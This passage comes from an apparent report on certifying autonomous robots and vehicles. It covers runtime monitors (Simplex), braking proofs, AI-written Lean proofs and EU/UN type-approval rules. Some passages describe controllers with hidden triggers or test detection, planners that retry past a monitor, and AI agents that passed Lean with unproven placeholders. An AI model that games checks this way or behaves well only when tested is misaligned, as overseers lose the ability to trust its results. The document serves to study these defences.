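Necula and Lee point out that the producer can make the proof easier by adding checks to the program. For example, the last instruction before the warehouse robot moves could make it wait if the reading indicates a person.

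### Programs that justify each answer

A program can also supply evidence for each answer it gives, so that nobody has to verify the program itself. Namjoshi and Zuck give the example of sorting in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. Given the list 7, 3, 5, a sorting program returns 3, 5, 7 and a certificate, 2, 3, 1, which lists each number's position in the original list. A separate checker confirms that the output is in order, that each number matches the position given for it, and that no position appears twice. Checking takes time proportional to the length of the list. Namjoshi and Zuck formally verified the checker, which works for any sorting program that supplies such certificates.

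Making a program certify its own results can take much less work than proving the program correct. For a 1,000-line component of a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code), a conventional proof took about 10,000 lines and more than a person-year. Making the component certify its own results took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. But this method gives the user a guarantee only for the runs that actually happen.

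Confirming that a warehouse robot's proposed route misses every shelf is much easier than finding a good route, so the robot could be designed to submit its routes for checking. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a certificate to individual actions of AI agents, including robots. The certificate would show that the action satisfies an agreed policy, and anyone could check it without repeating the agent's computation or seeing its private data.

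Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how to certify control programs, which never finish. Invalid certificates are also harder to handle in a robot. If a sorting program's certificate is invalid, the user can discard the answer and try another program, but a robot moving at two metres a second has to do something in the meantime.

### A simple controller that takes over

Simplex is an arrangement for building machines so that they can be checked. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which nobody has verified, normally drives the machine, while a simple safe controller stands by. A runtime monitor tracks the machine's behavior and selects which controller is in charge. The inventors of Simplex wanted a safe way to try out new controllers on critical systems and to update them during operation. Engineers now use it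 for controllers trained on data.

Only the monitor and the safe controller need a proof. The warehouse robot shows how short that proof can be. Let $v$ be the robot's speed and $a$ the deceleration that its brakes can always deliver. Let $t$ be the longest time from one distance reading until brakes ordered at the next reading take hold. The monitor stops the robot whenever the distance to a person is below

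$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose one reading is at or above this threshold and the next is below it. The robot travels at most $vt$ before the brakes take hold, which leaves at least $v^2/(2a)$, the distance it needs to stop from speed $v$. The robot therefore stops before it can push into the person, and any margin the certifier adds to the threshold becomes clearance. If the next reading is also at or above the threshold, the same argument applies from that reading. The robot must begin at rest and move only after a reading that passes. If it can speed up between readings, $v$ must be the highest speed it could reach before the brakes take hold.

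At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the threshold is 1.4 metres. At twice the speed it is 4.8 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The argument covers every speed and every length of run, and it does not depend on the main controller. If that controller contains the combination lock, it will issue the "enter" command after the twentieth correct reading, but the robot will still brake for anyone in its path. The robot will also brake if the controller has learned something new since the test, or if it can detect tests and behaves well only during them. The manufacturer can also update the controller without repeating the proof.

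*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for this independence. The main controller must have no other route to the motors, and the monitor must decide which actions are safe without relying on what the controller proposes. Suppose the monitor instead tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If its errors are independent, a controller that can keep submitting new proposals after a refusal has a 40% chance of getting an unsafe action accepted within 10 attempts and a 92% chance within 50. The controller does not have to be malicious, since many AI planners routinely try again after a refusal.

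If both conditions hold, then for any main controller, even one that someone replaces with a hostile one halfway through,

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{T} \alpha_k + \eta.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the risk that the monitor's set of permitted actions in cycle $k$ includes an unsafe one, and $\eta$ is the risk that the safety case for the backup controller and the physics is wrong. To keep the first term below one in a million over the 288,000 cycles of an eight-hour shift, the average risk per cycle must be below about $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, which nobody could show by testing cycles one at a time. A rule that the monitor computes exactly, such as the braking rule, adds no risk of its own, so all of $\alpha_k$ comes from the sensors.

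### What the sensors have to deliver

The braking proof assumes that the sensors detect every person within the threshold distance, in every direction the robot can travel. It also assumes that they don't overstate the distance, so if they can overstate it by 10 centimetres, the threshold must rise by 10 centimetres. Their readings must also be up to date, because a camera that has frozen on an image of an empty aisle will still show it as empty after someone walks in.

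People also move, and someone walking towards the robot at speed $u$ covers up to $u(t + v/a)$ before the robot stops. At 1.5 metres per second that adds 1.8 metres, which raises the threshold from 1.4 to 3.2 metres. Where shelves limit the sensors' view to 1 metre past a corner, the robot has to slow to about 1.6 metres per second, even if anyone behind the corner is standing still.

### Robots with proofs

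Engineers have proved much more realistic versions of the braking argument. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that steers along curves among obstacles that may move in any way up to a known top speed. Their proofs, which a theorem prover checked, combine the robot's decisions with the differential equations for its motion, and allow for delays and bounded errors in sensors and motors. They proved that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle and that no moving obstacle collides with it unless the robot has already stopped. They also proved that a robot obeying these rules can still reach a goal and get through an intersection.

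A proof about a model does not guarantee that the program on the robot matches the model. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the proof to the machine code of the monitor that checks the main controller's proposals. They proved that the robot stays within a set tolerance of its planned path, obeys speed limits, and can always reach its next waypoint. If the monitor cannot confirm that a proposal is safe, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

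The main proofs needed human guidance, but only once for a whole class of robots. Engineers can then change the controller or the hardware without writing new proofs, as long as the robot moves roughly as the model assumes. In a realistic simulator, several ordinary controllers stayed within the limits, while more aggressive ones broke the model's assumptions more often. The guarantee assumes perfect sensing, and avoiding collisions depends on another program choosing safe waypoints.

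Simplex also works with learned controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to path-following mobile robots whose main controller learned by imitating examples. The system stayed safe even when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. A common weakness of Simplex is that the monitor has to switch while the backup controller can still recover, so the backup keeps interrupting if engineers can certify recovery from only a small set of states. Jäger and colleagues address this by choosing between several backup controllers according to the situation, which gives the learned controller more freedom to act.

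None of this verifies the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that complete verification of realistic systems with learned components remains out of reach, so it recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and verification.

### AI agents as proof writers

In 1996, Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of generating proofs automatically to be one of the most serious obstacles to their method. AI agents have now removed much of that difficulty. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes an AI system called Gauss that wrote about 200,000 lines to verify a prize-winning solution to a sphere-packing problem. The lines are in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The mathematics that robot proofs need is also being added to Lean. *Foundations of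 Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) provides a library of checked theorems about when a controlled machine stays stable or within a safe set of states.

Language models have quickly become better at writing formal proofs. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) concerns a standard method for learning a model of an unknown machine from its responses. When the project began, language models invented theorems that did not exist and left gaps in proofs, so the authors wrote the core themselves. For a later revision, an AI agent added and proved the theorems stating that the finished program gives correct results.

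In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write all the code and proofs, while people reviewed only the specifications. Many verification tools rely on programs called solvers to confirm that no violation exists, and the agents built verified checkers for the solvers' answers. All 3,726 solver answers from a set of 20 programs passed. The checkers also exposed errors in five solvers, and Philipp found errors in three existing proof checkers. A certifier who relies on such tools without checking their answers could approve a robot because of a software bug.

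AI agents also cheat when they write proofs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that auditors rejected 19 of 44 AI-written proofs that Lean had accepted, because the 19 used a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result without proof. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, so a certifier can catch this automatically. Philipp also planted defects in his own system to test it. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the surrounding tools that enforce the rules on the agents let problems through in six places, which he then fixed.

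### Proving the wrong thing

A machine-checked proof shows that a robot meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot carries a box that sticks out 80 centimetres in front of its distance sensor. The box could hit someone even if the robot stops exactly as the proof requires. A proof checker would not detect this error, because the specification covers only the distance to the sensor, and the proof is correct about that distance.

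Such errors are common when AI systems write the specifications. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a benchmark for which models translated mathematical problems into Lean. Automatic checks of meaning rejected most of the translations Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors.

Defenders of formal proof reply that a specification is far shorter than a program, so people can examine it closely. In Philipp's system, a person and several AI agents review each specification before the system locks it, and the agents look for counterexamples that later serve as tests. Philipp concedes that a wrong specification can still get through. A robot that never moves satisfies almost any safety rule, so Bohrer and colleagues also proved that their robot can reach its waypoint. Attempting this second proof would have exposed a rule too strict to be useful.

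*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes a system that translates spoken or written instructions to a robot into explicit constraints that a person can inspect. This helps with misunderstood instructions, but it would not have revealed the overhanging box, whereas a physical test probably would have. Mitsch and colleagues note that testers can work with informal requirements such as "don't hit anything", and a tester who sees a box strike a dummy can recognize the problem without a formula.

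### When the floor is wet

Proofs also depend on a model of the physical world. If a spill halves the robot's braking power, stopping from 2 metres per second takes 2 metres instead of 1. A robot that relies on the 1.4-metre threshold may have only 1 metre left when its brakes take hold, in which case it will hit the person at about 1.4 metres per second.

The proof still holds, because it covers every value of $a$. With the lower value, the threshold becomes 2.4 metres. But someone has to know that the floor is wet to use that value. The monitors that Bohrer and colleagues use also compare the robot's movements with the model while the robot drives. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that such a monitor corrects the controller's actions and raises an alarm when the physics departs from the model. Weak brakes show up only when the robot brakes, so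 the alarm might come too late unless the robot regularly tests its brakes well away from people.

A wrong physical model can produce confident mistakes. Bray and Cheng (2026), in *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?*, studied simulated robots made of wheeled modules that can split up and recombine. After a 12-second test drive, the robot predicts what each new combination could do. In one example, a new combination needed a wheel to reach 86% of its top unloaded speed. The motor model fitted to the test drive put the wheel's limit at 92%, but the real limit was 77%, so the robot would have certified itself for a job it could not do.

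Bray and Cheng therefore add a safety margin, set by comparing predictions with known results. In 0.95% of test episodes, the robot still accepted a job it could not do, against a permitted limit of 10%. The guarantee is statistical and holds only for robots and faults like those used to set the margin.

### "Is that a person?"

The braking rule depends on the distance to a person, but nobody has formally defined what a person looks like to a camera. Sifakis and Harel (2023) raise this problem as part of a broader sceptical argument in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*. Autonomous machines usually perceive their surroundings with neural networks, and Sifakis and Harel argue that no rigorous method exists for validating systems that rely entirely on machine learning, and that traditional model-based engineering cannot handle the complexity of the environment.

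If a robot brakes for any solid object, its monitor needs only the distance to the nearest object in the robot's path, which a laser scanner can measure without recognising what the object is. This works well in an aisle that should be empty, but less well for a robot that has to push through plastic strip curtains or drive up to a pallet to lift it.

Another reply is to apply Simplex to perception as well as control, because a monitor that gets its distances from the same neural network as the main controller will miss the same people. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) does this for autonomous vehicles and notes the value of using different algorithms or kinds of sensor, which are less likely to make the same mistake.

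Better algorithms cannot remove the difficulty entirely, as a second theorem by Wan and colleagues shows. Suppose that two situations require different decisions, for example a heap of packaging that the robot may drive over and the same heap with a person underneath. Let $\delta$ measure how well the sensor readings distinguish them, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Let $\alpha$ be the risk of permitting an unsafe action and $\beta$ the chance of refusing a safe one that the robot needs. Then

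$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

If the readings are identical, $\delta$ is 0. A monitor that lets the robot drive over harmless packaging 90% of the time will also let it drive over a hidden person at least 90% of the time. The only remedies are to improve the sensors or to make the robot stop for every heap.

Testers have to determine statistically whether the sensors detect people often enough, and the rule of three applies. A monitor still makes testing easier, because testers can concentrate on whether the robot detects people in its path instead of on everything its main controller might do.

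### When stopping is dangerous

The proofs so far treat a stationary robot as safe. Mitsch and colleagues point out that a robot can satisfy this standard and still stop where another vehicle cannot avoid it. They therefore proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave other vehicles enough room to brake as well. For example, a forklift that travels at 3 metres per second, takes a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 4.5 metres to stop, so the robot must not stop any closer than that in front of it. This proof also requires the designer to know the weakest brakes and the slowest reactions that the robot will encounter.

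An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car should not stop on a level crossing. Simplex allows any backup controller that has been proved safe, so an aircraft's backup might circle or glide to a landing site. But simpler backups are easier to prove safe, and "brake hard" is about as simple as a controller can be. A backup that has to find somewhere to land needs its own perception and planning, which brings back some of the complexity that Simplex was meant to avoid.

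Robots that each stop safely can still fail to work as a system. If two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle and each stops for any solid object, they will stay there until someone moves them, even though both monitors have worked as proved. Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate whole systems of interacting machines. These methods would work well for finding this fault, since a simulated warehouse with a hundred robots would probably jam within minutes.

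## How certifiers combine inspection and testing

Vehicle regulators in Europe and Japan already use a procedure close to the one in the certification question. A manufacturer gives an approval authority a description of a new model and one or more examples of it. The authority examines the description and tests the examples. If both are satisfactory, it grants a type approval, which covers every vehicle later built to the same design. From then on, in a stage called conformity of production, the authority checks that the factory's quality control works, and it can take vehicles off the production line for testing.

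Conformity-of-production checks can reveal a batch of badly fitted cameras, but they are much less likely to reveal a design fault, because a car with that fault still matches the approved type. EU law therefore requires each member state to test vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 registered the year before. Even these tests find a design fault only if they recreate the conditions that trigger it.

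In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government can order a recall if a defect appears later. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force as of May 2026, according to a law firm's overview, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### The United Nations rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum of vehicle regulators adopted two matching sets of rules for systems that can do all the driving within a stated operational design domain. One set binds the countries that apply it and is meant for those that use type approval, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. These countries recognise one another's approvals. The other set is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country in that group decides whether to write it into national law.

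The binding set, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations sent the text to the participating countries on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026). A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must pass an audit of its safety management procedures for finding hazards, checking changes and dealing with incidents. It also submits a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and supports it with results from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Once the vehicles are in use, it must monitor them and report serious events.

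A co-chair of the drafting group told regulators that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority that finds the evidence weak may still demand audits, demonstrations or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

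### One approval in detail

The EU has its own scheme with the same parts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

Officials mostly inspect documents. The manufacturer lists every signal the system receives and everything it controls, with working ranges, and supplies diagrams of how the parts connect. It also explains what the vehicle does when something fails, and lets officials read its detailed hazard analysis on its premises. The regulation requires an outline of the software's architecture and development methods, but not the program itself or the parameters of any neural network. Officials therefore have less information than the verifier in the undecidability theorems, who can read the whole program. After reviewing the documents,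 they spot-check whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the manufacturer has built what the documents describe.

The audit of safety management leads to a separate certificate, valid for at most three years. The authority can check the company again at any time and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the company does not fix immediately.

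Simulation may support an approval but cannot be its only basis, so the authority must conduct or witness physical tests. On a track, the vehicle must avoid a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres an hour and a dummy cyclist crossing at 15. It must also drive over a manhole lid or a small branch without braking hard, so a car that stops for every object would fail. On the road, it must handle junctions, roundabouts, road works and officers directing traffic. Testers also feed false signals into individual components to see how the vehicle responds to simulated faults.

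Some requirements are formulas. If another car cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the vehicles' closing speed, $\beta$ is the braking deceleration, $\rho$ is the time to start braking and $\tau$ is the time for the brakes to reach full force. This is the warehouse robot's braking rule written as a time instead of a distance. With the regulation's values for an ordinary car (6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds), a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour gives 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, under the regulation, a collision may count as unavoidable.

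The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road layout, so a manufacturer cannot do what Volkswagen did and tune a vehicle to one published sequence. But the regulation sets no minimum number of vehicles, repetitions or kilometres. One of its few fixed amounts is five minutes for the lane-keeping test. The manufacturer has to show by argument that the vehicle would remain under control in conditions that nobody tests.

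### What the approval means

An EU approval means that the authority considers the remaining risk acceptable for the vehicle to enter service. The vehicle must not increase risk, overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, compared with a manually driven vehicle doing similar work. The certificate records the operational design domain, the top speed, the software version and the places whose traffic rules the manufacturer has considered, but it has no entry for a failure rate or a level of confidence. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety.

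A footnote in the regulation suggests a target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation for vehicles entering the market, though a manufacturer could justify another measure. Under the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would need well over two years to accumulate those hours, so road tests before approval cannot provide the evidence.

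The EU's small-series scheme also limits yearly registrations of each type to 1,500, according to Europalov, a database of European law. A limit like this reduces the harm an undiscovered fault can do while evidence accumulates. The EU lifted the limit for self-parking systems in March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). These systems drive slowly in a known building, so their approval covers far less than an approval for city traffic would.

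After approval, the manufacturer must report without delay any collision that causes serious damage or an injury needing medical help. Within a month, it must report other urgent problems, such as a vehicle that drove outside its operational design domain or failed to stop safely when it should have. Each year, it must also submit a report showing that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before approval.

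Collisions are rare, so regulators are also considering metrics that would show a change in safety sooner. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes recorded among human drivers. When a crash was compared with a stretch of ordinary driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly showed which was the crash about 88% of the time. Close approaches are much more common than crashes in a fleet, so a change in their frequency would show up earlier. But this metric, like replays of human accidents, may miss mistakes that only a machine would make.

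### Safety cases and narrower claims

A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it will not run into anyone in one particular building. This depends on several others:

- The robot brakes in time if its sensors report an obstacle. The evidence is a proof.
- The sensors report obstacles at the required distance. The evidence is several thousand trials with dummies.
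- The brakes and the floor stay in the condition that the proof assumes. The evidence is maintenance records and regular brake tests.
- Nothing the robot carries sticks out beyond its sensors. The evidence is a physical inspection and a rule for the staff who load it.

A certifier can challenge each item separately and see which kind of evidence supports it. The last item would have exposed the overhanging box that the proof in the previous section missed, if someone had thought to include it.

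The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want approval, and they decide which hazards appear in it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved already assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. Audits and independent tests are meant to counter this tendency, but an auditor who reads only the manufacturer's argument can miss the same hazards.

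The operational design domain limits the safety claim to stated conditions. A manufacturer may exclude snow, night driving or motorways, and then needs no evidence about them. But EU rules require the vehicle to recognise the limits of its domain and stop safely when it reaches them. A car approved only for dry weather therefore needs a reliable way to detect rain. A limit such as a boundary on a map is easy to enforce, but one such as "no unusual road layouts" requires the same perception and judgment that the manufacturer was trying to avoid certifying.

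### Industrial robots and humanoids

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robot arm as a product, and the other covers its installation in a workplace. The standard concentrates on protective functions such as emergency stops, speed limits and sensors that halt the arm when a person comes near, and does not require a certifier to predict everything the robot's program might do. Assessors review circuit diagrams, safety software and the risk assessment, then test the protective functions on the machine. If a robot may touch people, they also measure the force of the contact.

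A common requirement for such a function is fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Engineers calculate the rate from the components' failure records and the arrangement of the circuits, rather than running the robot for 3 million hours to demonstrate it. They rely on controlled development methods to keep faults out of the software. Whoever installs the robot must also check the finished workstation, so this scheme includes checks of every installation as well as the type.

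Many of these functions assume that cutting the power makes a robot safe, which isn't true of humanoid robots. A robot arm normally stops moving when it loses power, but a two-legged robot falls over and may land on someone. In 2025, ISO started work on a separate standard, 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Its drafters need to define a different safe state, such as a controlled crouch or sit, that the robot can reach even after a fault. The balance controller then becomes part of the safety system and needs its own safety evidence.

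### Machines that go on learning

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must take part if a system performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. In one permitted procedure, this body examines the technical documents and a representative specimen, and the manufacturer must then keep production in line with the approved type.

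The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in how the machine behaves after sale. Whatever it learns, the machine must not act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Like a runtime monitor, a fence or an independent speed limiter can enforce the limit on space without anyone having to predict what the machine will learn. The limit on task is harder to enforce, because two tasks may involve the same movements. The wording also leaves room for dispute over whether these requirements cover networks that learned during development but no longer change.

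### Why aircraft software gets approval without a measured failure rate

Tests cannot demonstrate that software meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so regulators judge it by evidence about how engineers developed it. The standard they accept, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. The objectives cover requirements, design, code and tests, and each piece of code must trace to a requirement.

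The standard also limits the number of tests. Suppose a program brakes if "a person is ahead or a sensor has failed, and the robot is moving". These three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but testers only have to show that each condition can change the decision on its own, which takes four tests here. For a decision with 20 conditions, the minimum is 21 tests instead of about a million.

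Developers must derive tests from the requirements and explain or remove any code that those tests never run. Approval does not establish that the software meets the billion-hour target, because nobody has measured what failure rate results from meeting the 71 objectives. The Boeing 787 passed aviation certification despite its faulty generator counter. The method is hard to apply to a neural network, since no requirement corresponds to an individual parameter.

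| Scheme | What certifiers inspect | What they test | Number of units | What approval means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles, EU | Safety argument, hazard analysis, company procedures | Chosen traffic scenarios and single faults | No minimum; further checks in production and on the market | No more risk than manual driving, in stated conditions |
| Industrial robots, ISO 10218 | Circuits, safety software, risk assessment | Stops, speed limits, contact forces | The type, then each installation | Protective functions meet the required level |
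| Learning safety systems, EU Machinery Regulation | Technical documents | A representative specimen | Often one, followed by production control | The type meets the legal safety requirements |
| Aircraft software, DO-178C | Requirements, design, code, test records | Every software requirement | One software version | Developers met the objectives for that level of danger |

### After a software update

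A type approval covers a particular design, and an update changes that design. The EU scheme for driverless vehicles therefore gives the approved software an identification number, which must change if an update alters the functions covered by the approval. Inspectors can read the number from a vehicle. The vehicle's event log also records which version was running, so investigators can separate evidence about old and new versions. Changes to the sensors or their positions on the vehicle require further assessment.

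The regulation adds very little for systems that continue to learn in use. The manufacturer must declare how such a system processes data, but the approval does not lapse after any set amount of learning.

Regulators disagree about how much to recheck after a model is updated. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies collect data, train models and control changes, instead of requiring a new approval for each update. Companies could then repair known faults quickly, rather than leaving them on the road for months while awaiting approval. But an audit of the process gives only indirect evidence about a particular update. Zhao and colleagues calculated that even slight doubt about a new version can require millions more test miles.

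Japan raised a related problem at about the same time. Some companies now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering, so a diagram of the software would show only one main component. Officials cannot easily see how such a model reaches its decisions, reproduce a failure or find its cause after an accident. Japan proposed that regulators first identify these problems and then decide whether such systems need separate requirements.

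### California's decision on Waymo and freeways

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA argued that the true test of automated driving systems will come from their operation. In California, for example, Waymo held permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and operate cars without drivers. On 11 November 2026, the DMV restricted both permits, barring the cars from freeways, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

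*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones that had continued despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

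Waymo said that the incidents at the Highway 101 site caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the DMV and other officials to resume freeway driving. It also suspended freeway trips in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had offered freeway trips. This was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

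The decision is consistent with Waymo's low rate of injury crashes, because that comparison left out freeways and the DMV was not relying on crashes. The DMV treated entering a closed work zone as a violation in itself. This is a reasonable way to use early evidence, because workers on foot may be behind the cones and a regulator should not have to wait for a car to hit someone. But the incidents do not give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many closures the cars had handled correctly. The three cars at Burlingame are also weaker evidence than three independent failures would be, because they probably ran the same or similar software and met the same closure.

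Both situations are on the EU's list of road tests, which includes cones, access restrictions and officers directing traffic. Passing those tests would not have ruled out the incidents. A car that mishandles one closure in 100 has a 90% chance of passing ten such tests. A fleet of these cars that meets 1,000 closures a week would mishandle about ten of them.

The state responded by shrinking the cars' operational design domain. It left city streets open to them but restricted freeway driving until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Recalls are another way to revise an earlier judgment, and for a driverless fleet a recall may involve only a software update. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one of two Waymo recalls that month did not yet have a fix. Until a fix exists, a company can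 reduce the risk only by limiting where or how the cars operate.

### How these schemes deal with the theoretical limits

The undecidability theorems do not prevent any of these schemes from working, because an authority can refuse any machine whose manufacturer fails to make a convincing case. As with checkable proofs, some safe machines will not be approved. Industrial robot standards avoid more of the difficulty by requiring checks of only a few protective functions instead of the whole program.

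Regulators knowingly accept the statistical limit. Aviation uses evidence about how a system was developed in place of a measured failure rate, and the vehicle rules combine a modest amount of testing with reports from use. In both cases, some of the evidence arrives only after the public is exposed to the machine. Authorities also accept that they cannot examine a whole design, so they make spot checks instead.

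Hidden triggers get less attention. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations and to protect the vehicle from tampering, but a trigger sequence that nobody foresees will not be in the hazard analysis. Dummies must resemble people to the vehicle's sensors, which makes it harder for a learned controller to recognise a test, and road tests in real traffic also help. But the regulation does not require officials to measure whether the controller can tell a test from ordinary driving.

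The reporting rules are also poorly suited to failures shared by a whole fleet. The yearly EU reports are expected to give events per hour or per kilometre, so a hundred unrelated mistakes spread over a year would produce the same rate as a hundred cars making the same mistake on one morning, although the second case is much more dangerous if the mistake is serious.

The UN rules also have simpler gaps. British officials reviewing Regulation No. 185 found some requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and some assessment instructions with no matching requirement. Regulators have begun to discuss amendments, and set up a series of workshops in October 2026 to compare how countries apply the rules.
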